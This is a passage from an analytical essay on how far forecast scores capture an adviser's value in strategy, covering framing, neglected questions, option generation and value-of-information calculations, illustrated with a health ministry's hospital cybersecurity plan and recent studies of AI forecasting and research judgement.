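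*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 54,756 questions built from 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and robotics. In one case, a person wants to take a national chain to a small claims court, but the branch they dealt with has closed. The right category for the legal issue is "courts". The test asks slanted questions about these facts, such as whether this is a consumer question, given the person's dissatisfaction with a store that closed. The slant can come from the answer the question names, from a selectively chosen fact, or from both. Many questions also appear in a negative form ("This is not a courts question, correct?"), so a model can't do well just by agreeing.

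Kim and colleagues tested nine models with freely available weights and found that a model could have good average accuracy and still almost never answer every version of a case correctly. This is a serious weakness because users see only the answer to their own wording. But getting every version right is very demanding. Each case with yes-or-no questions has at least 54 versions of them, so a model that was right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases. Some errors may also come from misreading negatives, which people do too. The models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the leading systems of late 2026 may well do better.

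Psychologists call this a "framing effect", where the wording changes the answer although the facts stay the same. Choosing a frame for a strategy instead changes which question needs an answer. A model could give the same accurate forecasts for grants and a deadline however the official slants the wording, and still leave out whether hospitals can treat patients while their systems are down. Resistance to slanted wording is also much easier to test, because the right answer stays the same, whereas nobody has an answer key for which problem the ministry should be solving.

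There is little direct evidence on whether AI systems propose better frames than people do. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slight advantage at identifying precise bottlenecks, but it was looking for gaps in papers that someone else had chosen. Many strategy scholars expect framing to remain a human job, but the research on objectives suggests that people working alone do it rather badly. Bond and colleagues' participants recognised many objectives they had failed to list, and a minister may similarly recognise a better problem when an adviser states it. It is therefore sensible to ask a model for several different statements of the problem, each with its own measure of success.

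## Noticing questions that nobody has asked

Grants, a deadline and a central team would all help hospitals install fixes, but only if there are fixes to install. The maker of an old scanner or blood analyser may stop issuing them. More money or technicians would then not help that machine, and the health ministry would do better to replace it or disconnect it from the network. Whether makers will keep issuing fixes for old equipment is therefore a neglected question, because nobody has asked it and the answer would change the decision.

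The ministry would not discover the problem by tracking its target, because the 30-day limit starts only when a fix becomes available. Hospitals could meet the target while using machines that have been vulnerable for years.

### How people notice that a plan is failing

Gettys and two colleagues, Frank Durso and Tom Dayton, proposed a model of how people detect problems. Someone with a plan imagines the actions and events that should lead to the goal, then compares them with what happens. The researchers' example is a doctor who gives penicillin to a patient with pneumonia, after which the patient develops a rash. To detect the problem, the doctor has to do four things:

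- notice that the rash was not part of the expected course of events
- connect the rash with the penicillin
- decide that it matters, because it could be an allergy that more penicillin would make worse
- imagine continuing the treatment, and conclude that it is no longer a good way to cure the patient.

If the doctor makes a mistake at any step, the treatment continues. Gettys and his colleagues illustrate such mistakes with accidents. One pilot's fuel gauges had just been repaired. When the reading dropped suddenly, the pilot apparently assumed that the gauges were faulty again, and ran out of fuel minutes later. After a de-icing crew treated the plane, another pilot took off from Washington, probably without checking that the ice was gone, and crashed.

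The second accident is closer to the ministry's situation, because the warning sign was something that failed to happen. Hospital IT staff receive a notice only when a maker publishes a fix.

The researchers had not tested this model because, Gettys says, it was too recent. Gettys expects to revise it once there are data. The accidents don't test it either, because the researchers sorted them into the model's categories afterwards, and it is hard to think of an accident that would not fit somewhere. The accidents are also an unusual sample, because people detect most problems in time.

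Even if the model is right, it describes people noticing a problem after something has departed from the plan. By the time a maker refuses to fix a scanner, the ministry may have spent its grants. To raise the question a year earlier, when it would be much more useful, an adviser has to look for the plan's assumptions. One easy way is to list every event the plan needs, including those outside the ministry's control, such as the maker publishing a fix.

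### Asking experts what would change their minds

The main attempt to find and score overlooked questions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, started from a final question that nobody can settle soon, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They then looked for nearer questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on risks from AI, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. A typical interview went as follows:

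- The interviewee estimated the probability of extinction.
- They brainstormed events that could happen by about 2030, were at least 10% likely, and would raise that estimate a lot.
- They chose the best one, made it more specific, and said what their estimate would be if it happened.
- They did the same for two later dates, building up a path of increasingly strong warning signs.

The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Wording questions precisely is slow work that few experts have practised. A separate team did this, so interviewees did not have to, and ended up with 75 forecasting questions.

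Some of these do seem to have been neglected. One member of the team took the 31 ideas about alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and looked for similar questions on public forecasting platforms. Existing questions covered little or none of 17 ideas, part of 12, and most or all of two. The team chose alignment because it came up much more often in the interviews than on the platforms, so the share of new ideas was probably lower on other topics. Several experts also said the interview made them think in new ways.

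The interviewers noticed one drawback. People tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than duller, likelier ones, so they might not mention something like the end of support for old scanners.

### Scoring a question by how much its answer would shift a forecast

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which here means how much a forecaster expects the answer to shift their belief about the final question. Call the final question U and the nearer question C. The formula is

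value = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

where D measures how far apart two probabilities p and q are:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when p and q are equal, so a question has no value if its answer would not change the forecast. The total is how much a forecaster expects the answer to the nearer question to improve their logarithmic score on the final one, so the formula extends forecast scoring from answers to questions.

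Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a cyberattack will stop treatment at a major hospital by 2030, and a 50% chance that makers will stop issuing fixes for old equipment before then. The forecaster would raise the 30% to 45% if the makers stopped, and lower it to 15% if they didn't. The value is

0.5 × 0.0498 + 0.5 × 0.0611 ≈ 0.055

Learning for certain whether the attack will happen would be worth 0.611, so the question about old equipment is worth about 9% of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues mainly report this percentage, because someone already nearly certain about the final question can't gain much from any answer.

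Eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities for most of 13 interview questions. For comparison, the researchers asked about ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). A gap this large would occur about one time in 40 if the two kinds of question were equally informative. Among questions with later dates, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

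With eight people, one unusual answer can change the average a lot. The top-scoring question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life. One superforecaster gave this only a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For that person the question was worth 25% of the maximum, while for the other seven it averaged about 0.5%. Without that single answer, the ninefold advantage would be closer to sixfold.

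The comparison also favoured the interview questions. Nine of the 13 had done well in an earlier screening by the same superforecasters and by stand-ins for the experts, whereas the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. Nobody had written the platform questions to shed light on extinction, and two of them, about AI-made films and chess-playing language models, scored 0.00%. It is unsurprising that questions written for that purpose did better. Still, the result shows that popularity is a poor guide to which questions are informative, at least for this group and topic.

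The screening was unreliable too. Superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers initially dropped the one that later scored highest, on whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people without the world responding effectively. A ministry that asks busy officials to skim a long list of questions could easily lose the best one too.

All of these scores are also forecasters' predictions about their own future beliefs. The first questions resolve in 2030, so the researchers can't check until then whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they predicted. Some forecasters struggled at first to give conditional probabilities that were consistent with one another.

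### Why the score can undervalue a neglected question

The formula takes a final question and a set of beliefs as inputs, and changing either can enormously change a question's value. The first row below shows the result for the forecaster from the example. The second is for someone who takes for granted that makers will keep issuing fixes, and the third uses the ministry's own target as the final question.

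| Final question | Chance that makers stop | Chance of final outcome if they stop | If they don't stop | Share of maximum value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will an attack stop treatment at a major hospital? | 50% | 45% | 15% | 9% |
| The same, for someone sure that fixes will continue | 2% | 45% | 15% | 1% |
| Will hospitals meet the 10% target? | 50% | 42% | 38% | 0.1% |

People often neglect a question because they think they know the answer, and such a question gets a low score, as the second row shows. If an adviser then produced evidence that makers were planning to stop, and the forecaster moved from 2% to 50%, the forecaster's estimate of the attack risk would rise from 16% to 30%. That shift is a large part of the benefit of raising the question, but a score based on the forecaster's earlier beliefs doesn't include it.

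In the third row, the makers' decision slightly improves the chance of meeting the target, because hospitals have fewer fixes to install. The formula therefore gives the question a very low score. But asking it might persuade the ministry that the target is a bad one, which could be more useful than any forecast about the target. The formula leaves out this benefit because it takes the final question as given. A high score doesn't guarantee that a question matters to a decision either, because the formula measures shifts in belief, and a large shift may leave the best option unchanged.

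The institute's own data suggest how much present beliefs matter. The superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 0.25% on average, and a separate group of 11 worried experts put it at 17%. The two groups disagreed sharply about four of the 13 questions that both of them rated:

| Question | Superforecasters: share of maximum (rank) | Experts: share of maximum (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- |
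| Will there be no AI that is both very capable and aligned by 2070? | 0.37% (7th) | 14.71% (1st) |
| Will machines match human intelligence before 2040? | 0.14% (12th) | 4.19% (3rd) |
| Will specialists say by 2030 that making an extinction-level pathogen is feasible? | 1.37% (4th) | 0.18% (12th) |
| Will AI be buying over $1 million of goods a year by itself by 2030? | 0.02% (13th) | 0.98% (7th) |

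Only four to six experts rated each question, so some of this pattern is probably noise. But if it is real, one group would think an adviser who raised the question about aligned AI was brilliant, while the other would see little point in the question. Beliefs also change. When the institute surveyed the superforecasters again some months later, two of the seven who replied had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, perhaps because of events or because the exercise had made them think.

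*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post about work with Rajashree Agrawal, offers a partial remedy. It uses the same formula but doesn't require a person's probabilities to be consistent. If considering a question leads someone to revise their estimate, the question gets some credit, even if its answer would make no further difference. McCaslin and colleagues instead asked people to correct inconsistent answers, which removes this credit.

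The post also suggests that people compare the questions on which their estimates depend. A hospital engineer might list the makers' support policies, which a minister would never have thought to include. The comparison brings the question to the minister's attention, even if the two disagree about how likely the makers are to end support.

### Software that writes forecasting questions

The institute's method took more than 20 interviews and a team of writers, but AI systems can now write precise questions in bulk. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company forecasts to start from. The agents searched the web, proposed 14,073 questions, and wrote detailed rules for settling each one. Other agents rejected any question that seemed ambiguous, too easy, or hard to settle,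 and the software removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

A human forecaster checked 100 of these and found three that nobody could settle as written, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Bosse and colleagues therefore estimate that about 96% of their questions are sound, compared with about 92% of the human-written questions on Metaculus. But outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions called 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

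"Sound" here means only that events can settle the question. The agents asked whether the United States would record at least 2,000 measles cases in 2025, and whether Coco Gauff would be the women's tennis tour's player of the year. Both questions are equally well formed, but only the first answer might lead a health ministry to change its plans. Bosse and colleagues list relevance to a decision as a secondary quality because it depends on who is deciding. That is reasonable given that they wanted to test AI forecasters.

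Some features that make a good test question also make neglected questions less likely to be included. Every question had to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025, which excludes slow developments such as makers gradually abandoning old equipment. Bosse and colleagues also started each question from an existing article, partly because models kept repeating themselves when they had to suggest topics unaided. The software would probably ask about whatever its article covered, such as the date a scanner maker will end its support, on which it would probably write an excellent question, or the grants in an article about hospital grants.

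The same study includes a more promising test, based on results instead of beliefs. For 500 of the forecasting questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions. GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Good subquestions may explain some of the improvement, but the system also did more research, and did it two days later, when more was known. The improvement also fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

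The forum post describes a contest at the 2023 Manifest conference in which AI-written questions scored higher on average than people's questions. Half the room wrote questions that would help to forecast something difficult, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half scored the questions with the value-of-information formula, without knowing that some came from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task. The contest was tiny, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the contest would be worth repeating properly.

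### Choosing what to investigate

Researchers choose between questions whenever they decide which experiment to run next. In some fields the results come back within hours, so it is possible to measure how well someone chooses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI system under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI agent always wrote the code, so a system could not compensate for poor choices by programming well. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

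Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically reached the same result in less than half the computing time. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. AI systems can therefore be very good at deciding what to find out next when they have a fixed goal and quick feedback.

A clear measure of progress seems to help a lot. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid how they would score the results. Both models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few for either drop to be statistically significant. The models responded by building their own tests, but the weaker model's tests often predicted the real score badly. The ministry has a harder task, because it has to decide what the score should be.

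Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions contained one either, so this is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds. Sensible combinations of known methods were apparently enough to do well.

The study supplied the problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. They note that most other tests of research judgement are retrospective, such as asking a model to rank finished papers. Such tests can't show whether a model would notice a neglected question, because a finished paper addresses a question that someone has already asked.

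*SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) describes a program that looks for research problems that several papers point to but no single paper states. The program extracts short statements from each paper, such as "this method assumes X" or "this method fails under Y", and links them in a graph. It then searches the graph for patterns, for instance several methods that fail under the same condition, or a limitation that many papers mention and none addresses. AI agents argue for and against each candidate problem before the program writes it up.

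Gharat and Komiyama give an example from the theory of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. A popular method had been proved to work well, but the proof assumed that payouts had an upper limit. For years, nobody knew what would happen with occasional enormous payouts. A reader could have found this gap by asking which assumption the papers shared.

Hospital incident reports could contain a gap of this kind. If 40 hospitals each report one machine that nobody will fix, each report looks like a local problem. Someone who read all 40 would soon ask whether manufacturers were abandoning old equipment. AI systems can read and compare thousands of dull documents for little money, and most officials will never do it, so this may be the most useful thing an AI adviser can do about neglected questions.

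The evidence for the program itself is weak. It produced 15 problems from 1,250 papers in five areas of machine learning, and five AI judges gave them an average score of 5.99 out of 10. Another idea generator averaged 4.55 with the same small model and 5.84 with a version of Claude Opus. But the judges rated only how well each problem was stated. The program's lead over the Claude Opus version came from criteria such as citing sources and admitting ambiguities, which the program is designed to do. The Claude Opus version scored higher for clarity and for avoiding trivial problems. The program checks for earlier answers only within its own collection of papers, and the judges did not search elsewhere, so some of the 15 problems may not be neglected.

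### Does finding problems predict later success?

If some people are reliably better at finding problems, an organisation could look for those people instead of trying to score each question. The best-known evidence comes from the 1960s, when the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave 31 art students about an hour to arrange some objects and draw them. According to Boing Boing's *A 1964 art school study predicted who would still be painting*, some students settled on a sketch quickly, while others spent most of the hour deciding what to draw, and a few were still moving the objects around after 50 minutes. A panel of art critics judged the slower group's drawings more original.

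Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them. Of the 11 who had ranked lowest on problem finding, eight had given up art, while the top-ranked students were still painting. According to edCircuit, an education website, the problem finders were still the more successful group when the researchers followed up again 11 years later. The psychologist Keith Sawyer writes in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, published by The MIT Press Reader, that many later researchers have reached similar conclusions about other kinds of creative work.

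Predicting careers over such a long period from an hour's behaviour is impressive, but the sample was only 27 people in one profession. The students who cared most about art may have spent longer on the drawing and also put up with more years of poverty. Critics and dealers also help decide which artists succeed, and they may share the tastes of the critics who judged the drawings. In that case, judged originality and later success partly reflect the same tastes.

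Finding a problem in strategy also differs from finding one in art. An artist can choose almost any subject, and nobody can say the artist should have drawn something else. The ministry's adviser has to notice a particular fact about old scanners, which probably depends at least as much on knowing hospitals as on a general tendency to explore before starting.

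## How much of an adviser's value goes unscored

Forecast scores can measure how well an adviser forecasts for the health ministry, but not how much the adviser helps by adding options, framing the problem better or raising neglected questions. Nobody seems to have directly measured how the benefit divides between these two kinds of help in real strategic decisions. But we can calculate how much each could add in simple cases, and the calculations show what the division depends on.

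### The most that better forecasts can add

In this section, the value of information means how much an answer should improve a decision, not how far it should shift a belief. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) defines it as the most a decision-maker should pay to observe something uncertain before choosing.

*Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) gives an example in which there is a 30% chance of rain, carrying an umbrella is a $5 nuisance, and getting wet costs $50. Without a forecast, it is better to carry the umbrella, because going without it would cost $15 on average. Someone who knew the weather would carry it only on rainy days, at an average cost of $1.50, so perfect information is worth $3.50. A realistic forecast, which predicts 90% of rainy days and 80% of dry days correctly, lowers the average cost to $3.55, so it is worth $1.45, or 41% of the maximum.

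The same calculation works for any fixed menu:

value of perfect information = average result when choosing with foresight − best average result without it

A forecast that people use sensibly is worth between zero and this amount. Doss-Gollin adds that forecasts are worth most when the choice is close. If one option is obviously best, even a much better forecast adds little.

Suppose the ministry already knows that its three options have a 40%, 35% and 20% chance of success, so it plans to pay grants. With perfect foresight, it would know which of the three would succeed and would fail only if none of them would. If their outcomes are independent, its chance of success would be

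1 − 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.80 = 68.8%

Foresight would add 28.8 percentage points, more than any real forecaster could provide. Adviser X would provide none of that gain, because the ministry already knows the probabilities that X reports.

The assumption of independence matters a lot. If grants would work in every situation where a deadline or no action would, foresight would add nothing. If no two options would ever work in the same situation, foresight would raise the chance of success to 95%. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since well-run hospitals are likely to meet the target under any policy.

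The limit also assumes that the ministry starts with sound probabilities. If it wrongly believed that no action was best, X's forecasts would raise its chance of success from 20% to 40%.

### What a new option adds

A new option helps only if it is better than the best existing one, and the ministry can ignore it otherwise. Its expected contribution is therefore

gain from a new option = average of max(0, value of the new option − value of the current best)

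The central team has a 60% chance of success, 20 percentage points more than the 40% from grants. If the adviser starts with a one in four chance of thinking of an option as good as the central team, and would otherwise find nothing better than grants, the search is worth an expected 5 points.

Either source of value can be larger. In this example, perfect foresight adds 28.8 points, more than the central team's 20. A team with a 75% chance of success would add 35 points, more than perfect foresight, while one with a 45% chance would add only 5.

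The two gains also affect each other. With all four options and perfect foresight, the ministry would succeed 87.5% of the time. Foresight then adds 27.5 points instead of 28.8. That drop is small, but a new option can reduce a forecast's value much more. Suppose the person with the umbrella discovers a rain cape that keeps them completely dry and is only a $2 nuisance to carry. The forecast is then worthless because the best choice is to take the cape every day. Even when the forecast is for dry weather, going out unprotected costs about $2.50 on average.

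Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, works out when a new option has this effect. In one example, a doctor treating an injured hand can either do nothing or put on a cast. If surgery becomes available, the doctor should use it only when confident that a bone is broken and out of place, so information is at least as valuable as before, whatever the doctor currently believes. Gentle exercises, if added instead, would be a reasonable compromise for an unsure doctor. A little more information would then no longer change that doctor's choice of treatment, so it would be worth nothing.

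A ministry should likewise expect forecasts to become less useful when an adviser finds an option that works fairly well in most circumstances, and more useful when an adviser finds one suited to particular circumstances.

### A model of choosing from a list

A simple model shows how forecasting skill trades off against the number of options. Suppose the options' true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the adviser's estimates of them have a correlation of r with the true values. On average, an option whose estimate is z standard deviations above the mean has a true value that is r × s × z above the mean.

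The ministry chooses the option with the highest estimate. Let m(n) be the expected highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Then

expected gain over choosing at random = r × s × m(n)

The table gives this gain as a multiple of s.

| Correlation between estimates and true values | 3 options | 10 options | 100 options |
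| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 1.08 | 1.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 1.39 | 2.26 |

With a correlation of 0.5, going from three options to ten helps about as much as raising the correlation to 0.9. For most strategic questions, a correlation of 0.9 is probably out of reach, but finding seven more options is often easy. The new options have to be as good on average as the first three.

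Suppose an adviser makes both improvements, raising the gain from 0.42 to 1.39. The extra options account for 65% of the increase if the ministry counts the better forecasts first, but only 36% if it counts the extra options first. Neither order is more correct, because skill and the number of options multiply each other's effects. So even with every number known, the unscored share of the increase could reasonably be put at 36% or 65%.

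Long lists of options also make the winner look better than it is, because the option with the highest estimate has usually had an error in its favor. If each estimate is the true value plus random error, and the correlation between estimates and true values is 0.5, then on average only a quarter of the winner's apparent lead over the average option is real.

### Where the model breaks down

People and AI systems tend to list variations on the same idea, and similar options give the ministry less to choose between. If the options' true values have a correlation of 0.8, the useful spread falls from s to s × √(1 − 0.8), or 0.45s. Ten such options are worth less than three unrelated ones. In practice the loss would be larger, because similar options are also harder to rank.

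Rare, extreme options make the model err in the other direction, because extra options then help much more than the bell curve implies, provided that the adviser recognises the exceptional one. Suppose one option in 100 would solve the ministry's problem completely and the rest are mediocre. A list of three has a 3% chance of including it, and a list of 100 has a 63% chance. The correlation r is a poor measure of whether the adviser would recognise it, because an adviser can rank 99 mediocre options well and still overlook the best.

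A wrong frame does the most damage. The model measures value by the ministry's own target. Suppose success on that target has a correlation of f with what the ministry should care about, such as whether patients get treated. The real gain is then

f × r × s × m(n)

If f is 0.2, perfect estimates of 100 options produce a gain of 0.50s. With the right target, an adviser whose estimates have a correlation of only 0.6 produces slightly more from three options. If f is negative, for instance because hospitals meet the target by hiding their worst machines, better forecasts make the outcome worse.

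Asking a neglected question, such as whether makers will keep issuing fixes, can raise r or n, or reveal that f is low. A forecast score would reflect only the change in r.

### What scored selection is worth in practice

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* describes a late 2025 tournament that measured something close to r. Csaszar and two colleagues chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They gave each forecaster summaries of about 500 words that left out the projects' names and the amounts raised so far. Nineteen AI models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more. Between them, 346 managers made the same comparisons. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera without using any technology. The researchers deposited the predictions in a public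 archive before the results came in.

| | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by top five picks, as a share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The best of 19 models will have been partly lucky, and its lead over the best investor fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the ranking also looks like noise, since a very small Gemma model beat Claude Opus 4.1. But the researchers repeated the test on 26 new projects, without human forecasters, and the leading models did nearly as well. GPT-5 at the high reasoning setting reached 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.63. So good models probably really were better at this task than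 most experienced people, and newer models may be better still.

Putting these correlations into the selection model gives a rough idea of what the improvement is worth. If the best model chose from three options, an adviser as good as the best investor could match it by choosing from seven or eight. If the model chose from 30, the adviser would need more than 1,000. Better evaluation is therefore worth more to people who already have many options, such as investors who receive hundreds of pitches, than to a ministry that has thought of three.

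The tournament also illustrates the problem of extreme options, since the top five projects raised about 88% of all the money. Individual projects raised between $10 and $481,926. The managers' combined ranking was barely better than chance overall, but it put most of the big successes near the top. The best investor ranked the projects much more accurately but would have chosen a much worse portfolio. So an accuracy score can be a poor guide to an adviser's value even when someone else supplies all the options.

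Nobody in the tournament could propose a better product, suggest a lower price, or object that raising money on Kickstarter is a weak test of a business. The researchers say they isolated evaluation, and suggest that people may now contribute most by framing questions beforehand and acting on the forecasts afterwards. This is plausible, but the tournament provides no evidence for it because the researchers did all the framing themselves.

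### Two ladders

The introductory essay *Can AI Do Strategy?* divides strategic thinking into four levels, which it calls a causal ladder. The ladder extends an earlier one by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies cause and effect. The last two columns apply the four levels to the hospital case.

| Level | Question | Hospital case | What a forecast score covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
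| 1 | What will happen if present trends continue? | How many hospitals will miss the target if the ministry does nothing? | The answer |
| 2 | What happens if we do something familiar? | How much would another round of grants help? | The answer, if the ministry pays the grants |
| 3 | What would happen if we tried something new to us? | Would a central team work here, as it has in another industry? | The answer, once somebody has proposed the team and the ministry adopts it |
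| 4 | What new approach would make a better future possible? | How could hospitals keep treating patients without computers? | Forecasts about the approach, but not the idea itself |

According to the essay, the top two levels could arguably create orders of magnitude more value than the bottom two. If so, most of the value of strategic advice goes unscored. But the essay offers examples such as Walmart and the Apple Macintosh instead of an estimate, and both are famous because they succeeded. Many other companies have bet on a new theory of their industry and disappeared. Including them would lower the average value created, though it might still be high.

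The second ladder describes how much freedom organisations give an AI system. It can work like an analyst who summarises information, an associate who suggests options within someone else's frame, a unit manager who makes recurring decisions within limits, or a chief executive. The essay expects organisations to delegate more when they can do the following:

- score the system's decisions credibly and repeatedly
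- contain or reverse its mistakes
- state the objective in a way that is hard to game
- hold someone responsible for the results.

A task can meet all four conditions without being especially valuable. Organisations that follow this path will rely on AI first for tasks where little of an adviser's value goes unscored. They may then assume that a system with an excellent record on routine pricing will also notice when the company is in the wrong business, although the record contains no evidence of that ability. The essay acknowledges that strategy has no shared benchmarks for generating options or framing problems.

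### Why strategy scholars disagree

Much of the disagreement about AI in the panel debate *Can AI Do Strategy?* comes from panelists valuing different parts of a strategist's job. Csaszar defines strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value, which makes foresight the central skill. He wants researchers to make strategy verifiable by building three kinds of test: predictions of real outcomes, expert ratings of AI plans against human ones, and examinations of abilities such as causal reasoning. Only the first produces a forecast score, so even Csaszar, the debate's strongest advocate of measurement, thinks forecasts are not enough.

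Felin's argument that AI recombines the past is partly about extreme options. He cites a 2025 study by Bonelli of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools. These investors invested more in companies that resembled earlier successes and less in the unusual ones that occasionally became enormous. Felin also cites research by Gius in which disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. If Felin is right, a tool can improve an investor's average forecast while making the portfolio worse.

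The venture capital study is a real warning, but it concerns selection among existing companies, so it can't show whether AI can invent a strategy. The Kickstarter tournament also provides contrary evidence on selection, since several models found most of the biggest successes. But a crowdfunding hit is much less extreme than a company worth billions, and neither study settles how well AI would find such companies.

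Hullman argues that organisations work out what they want while they are making a strategy. They ask a question, learn something, and revise the goal. She therefore thinks people have to stay involved, or the strategy may serve goals they no longer hold. She also cites research showing that language models can be surprisingly poor at noticing missing information, though they are good at finding a particular fact in a long document. That weakness would matter for an adviser meant to notice neglected questions, but models are improving quickly and the finding may not last.

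Sako puts the most weight on framing, which corresponds to f in the selection model. She points out that professionals, unlike exam candidates, have to formulate the problem themselves. In her view, AI can suggest problems and options, but people still have to choose which problem is worth solving for their own organisation. This is a good argument that framing is valuable, but a weaker argument that people will always do it better, because they overlook many of their own objectives.

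Karim Lakhani, another panellist, objects that critics compare AI with an ideal strategist, when real executives mostly rely on rules of thumb and incomplete information. He describes an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 did 40% better on tasks within the model's abilities and 20% worse on a task outside them. Comparing AI with real people's work is right for a ministry deciding whether to use it, but the comparison only helps if someone can tell whether the ministry's task is within the model's abilities.

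A field can improve on its usual measures while neglecting more questions. The sociologist James Evans and his colleagues found that scientists who adopted AI tools received far more citations, but the range of questions they studied shrank as they moved towards established areas with plenty of data. The tools may not have caused all of this, because scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in the first place.

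### Do forecasting systems need to invent anything?

Suppose the United States has tried for 20 years to persuade another government to sign an agreement, and forecasters give it a 10% chance of happening within a year. Then a new ambassador stops concentrating on the executive, visits every member of parliament, and promises American goodwill to those who publicly support the agreement. The government signs. The 10% forecast gets a very poor Brier score of 0.81, although it may have been perfectly reasonable for the approaches anyone had tried. The ambassador gets no score for finding the approach that worked.

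This is a good example of value that forecasts miss, but the government could still have learned from the forecast of a 10% chance that its usual approach was failing and that it needed a new one. Much strategic work is also more routine than this. A hedge fund analyst, for instance, can be very useful by judging existing investments slightly better than other people do. A forecasting system that never invents anything can help a ministry avoid its worst option, which in the hospital example is worth as much as the central team.

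### What raises or lowers the unscored share

No general percentage exists for how much of an adviser's value goes unscored. In the hospital example, the share ranges from none to all. If the ministry already plans to pay grants, X's forecasts add nothing and the central team adds 20 points, so all of the value is unscored. If the ministry was going to do nothing, the forecasts add 20 points and the team adds another 20, so half is unscored. If the ministry was going to do nothing and the central team had only a 35% chance of success, the team would add nothing and the forecasts would account for all the value.

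Forecast scores tend to miss a large share of an adviser's value when the list of options is short and quickly drawn up, and the decision-maker is free to do something else. The same is true when the choice between the existing options is obvious, because better forecasts will not change it, and when the official target is only loosely connected to what people care about. Decisions to reorganise a hospital system or take a company into a new business often have several of these features.

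Forecast scores miss a smaller share of an adviser's value when many options arrive from outside, as they do for investors and for foundations that receive hundreds of applications. The share is smaller still if the objective is simple and the decision recurs, because people have had time to find good options and correct the objective. A law may also fix the options. A legislator who can only vote yes or no on a final bill needs a good forecast of its effects much more than a third option at that point.

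Extra options are worth little if nobody can tell which are good. In the selection model, the gain from adding options falls to zero when r is zero. Accurate forecasts therefore make a creative adviser more valuable in many cases. But once every adviser can buy equally good forecasts from the same few AI companies, forecasts no longer give a client a reason to prefer one adviser to another. Forecasting might still account for half the value of the advice, but nearly all the difference in value between advisers would come from the options, frames and questions that the score leaves out.

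## Partial checks on options, frames and questions

Five checks could help a client choose between advisers whose forecasts are equally good. Each gives the health ministry a standard that a forecast score lacks, such as a list of options that experts would have named, or the result of trying an option in a game. All five are less objective than a Brier score, and an adviser can do well on any of them without giving better advice.

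| Check | What goes in | What number comes out | Has anyone run it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind comparison | Unlabelled options from people and AI | How much the best option improves when the AI's are included | Partly: studies compare AI and human ideas, but mostly by ratings |
| Reference list | Options or objectives pooled from experts | The share that the adviser produces | With people, and loosely with AI |
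| Past case | An old problem and the documents available at the time | How often the adviser finds what people found later | For forecasts, but apparently not for options |
| Replayable game | A saved position and the adviser's plan | How much the plan changes the score | Yes, on a small scale |
| Later evaluation | A written strategy and a commitment to grade it later | A forecast of the grade | Apparently only proposed |

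### Mixing AI and human options

The ministry's staff write down their options, which are grants, a deadline and no action. An AI system writes a separate list that includes the central team. Someone puts all the options into the same style, removes any sign of who wrote them, and shuffles them. Independent forecasters then estimate each option's chance of meeting the ministry's target, and the ministry calculates

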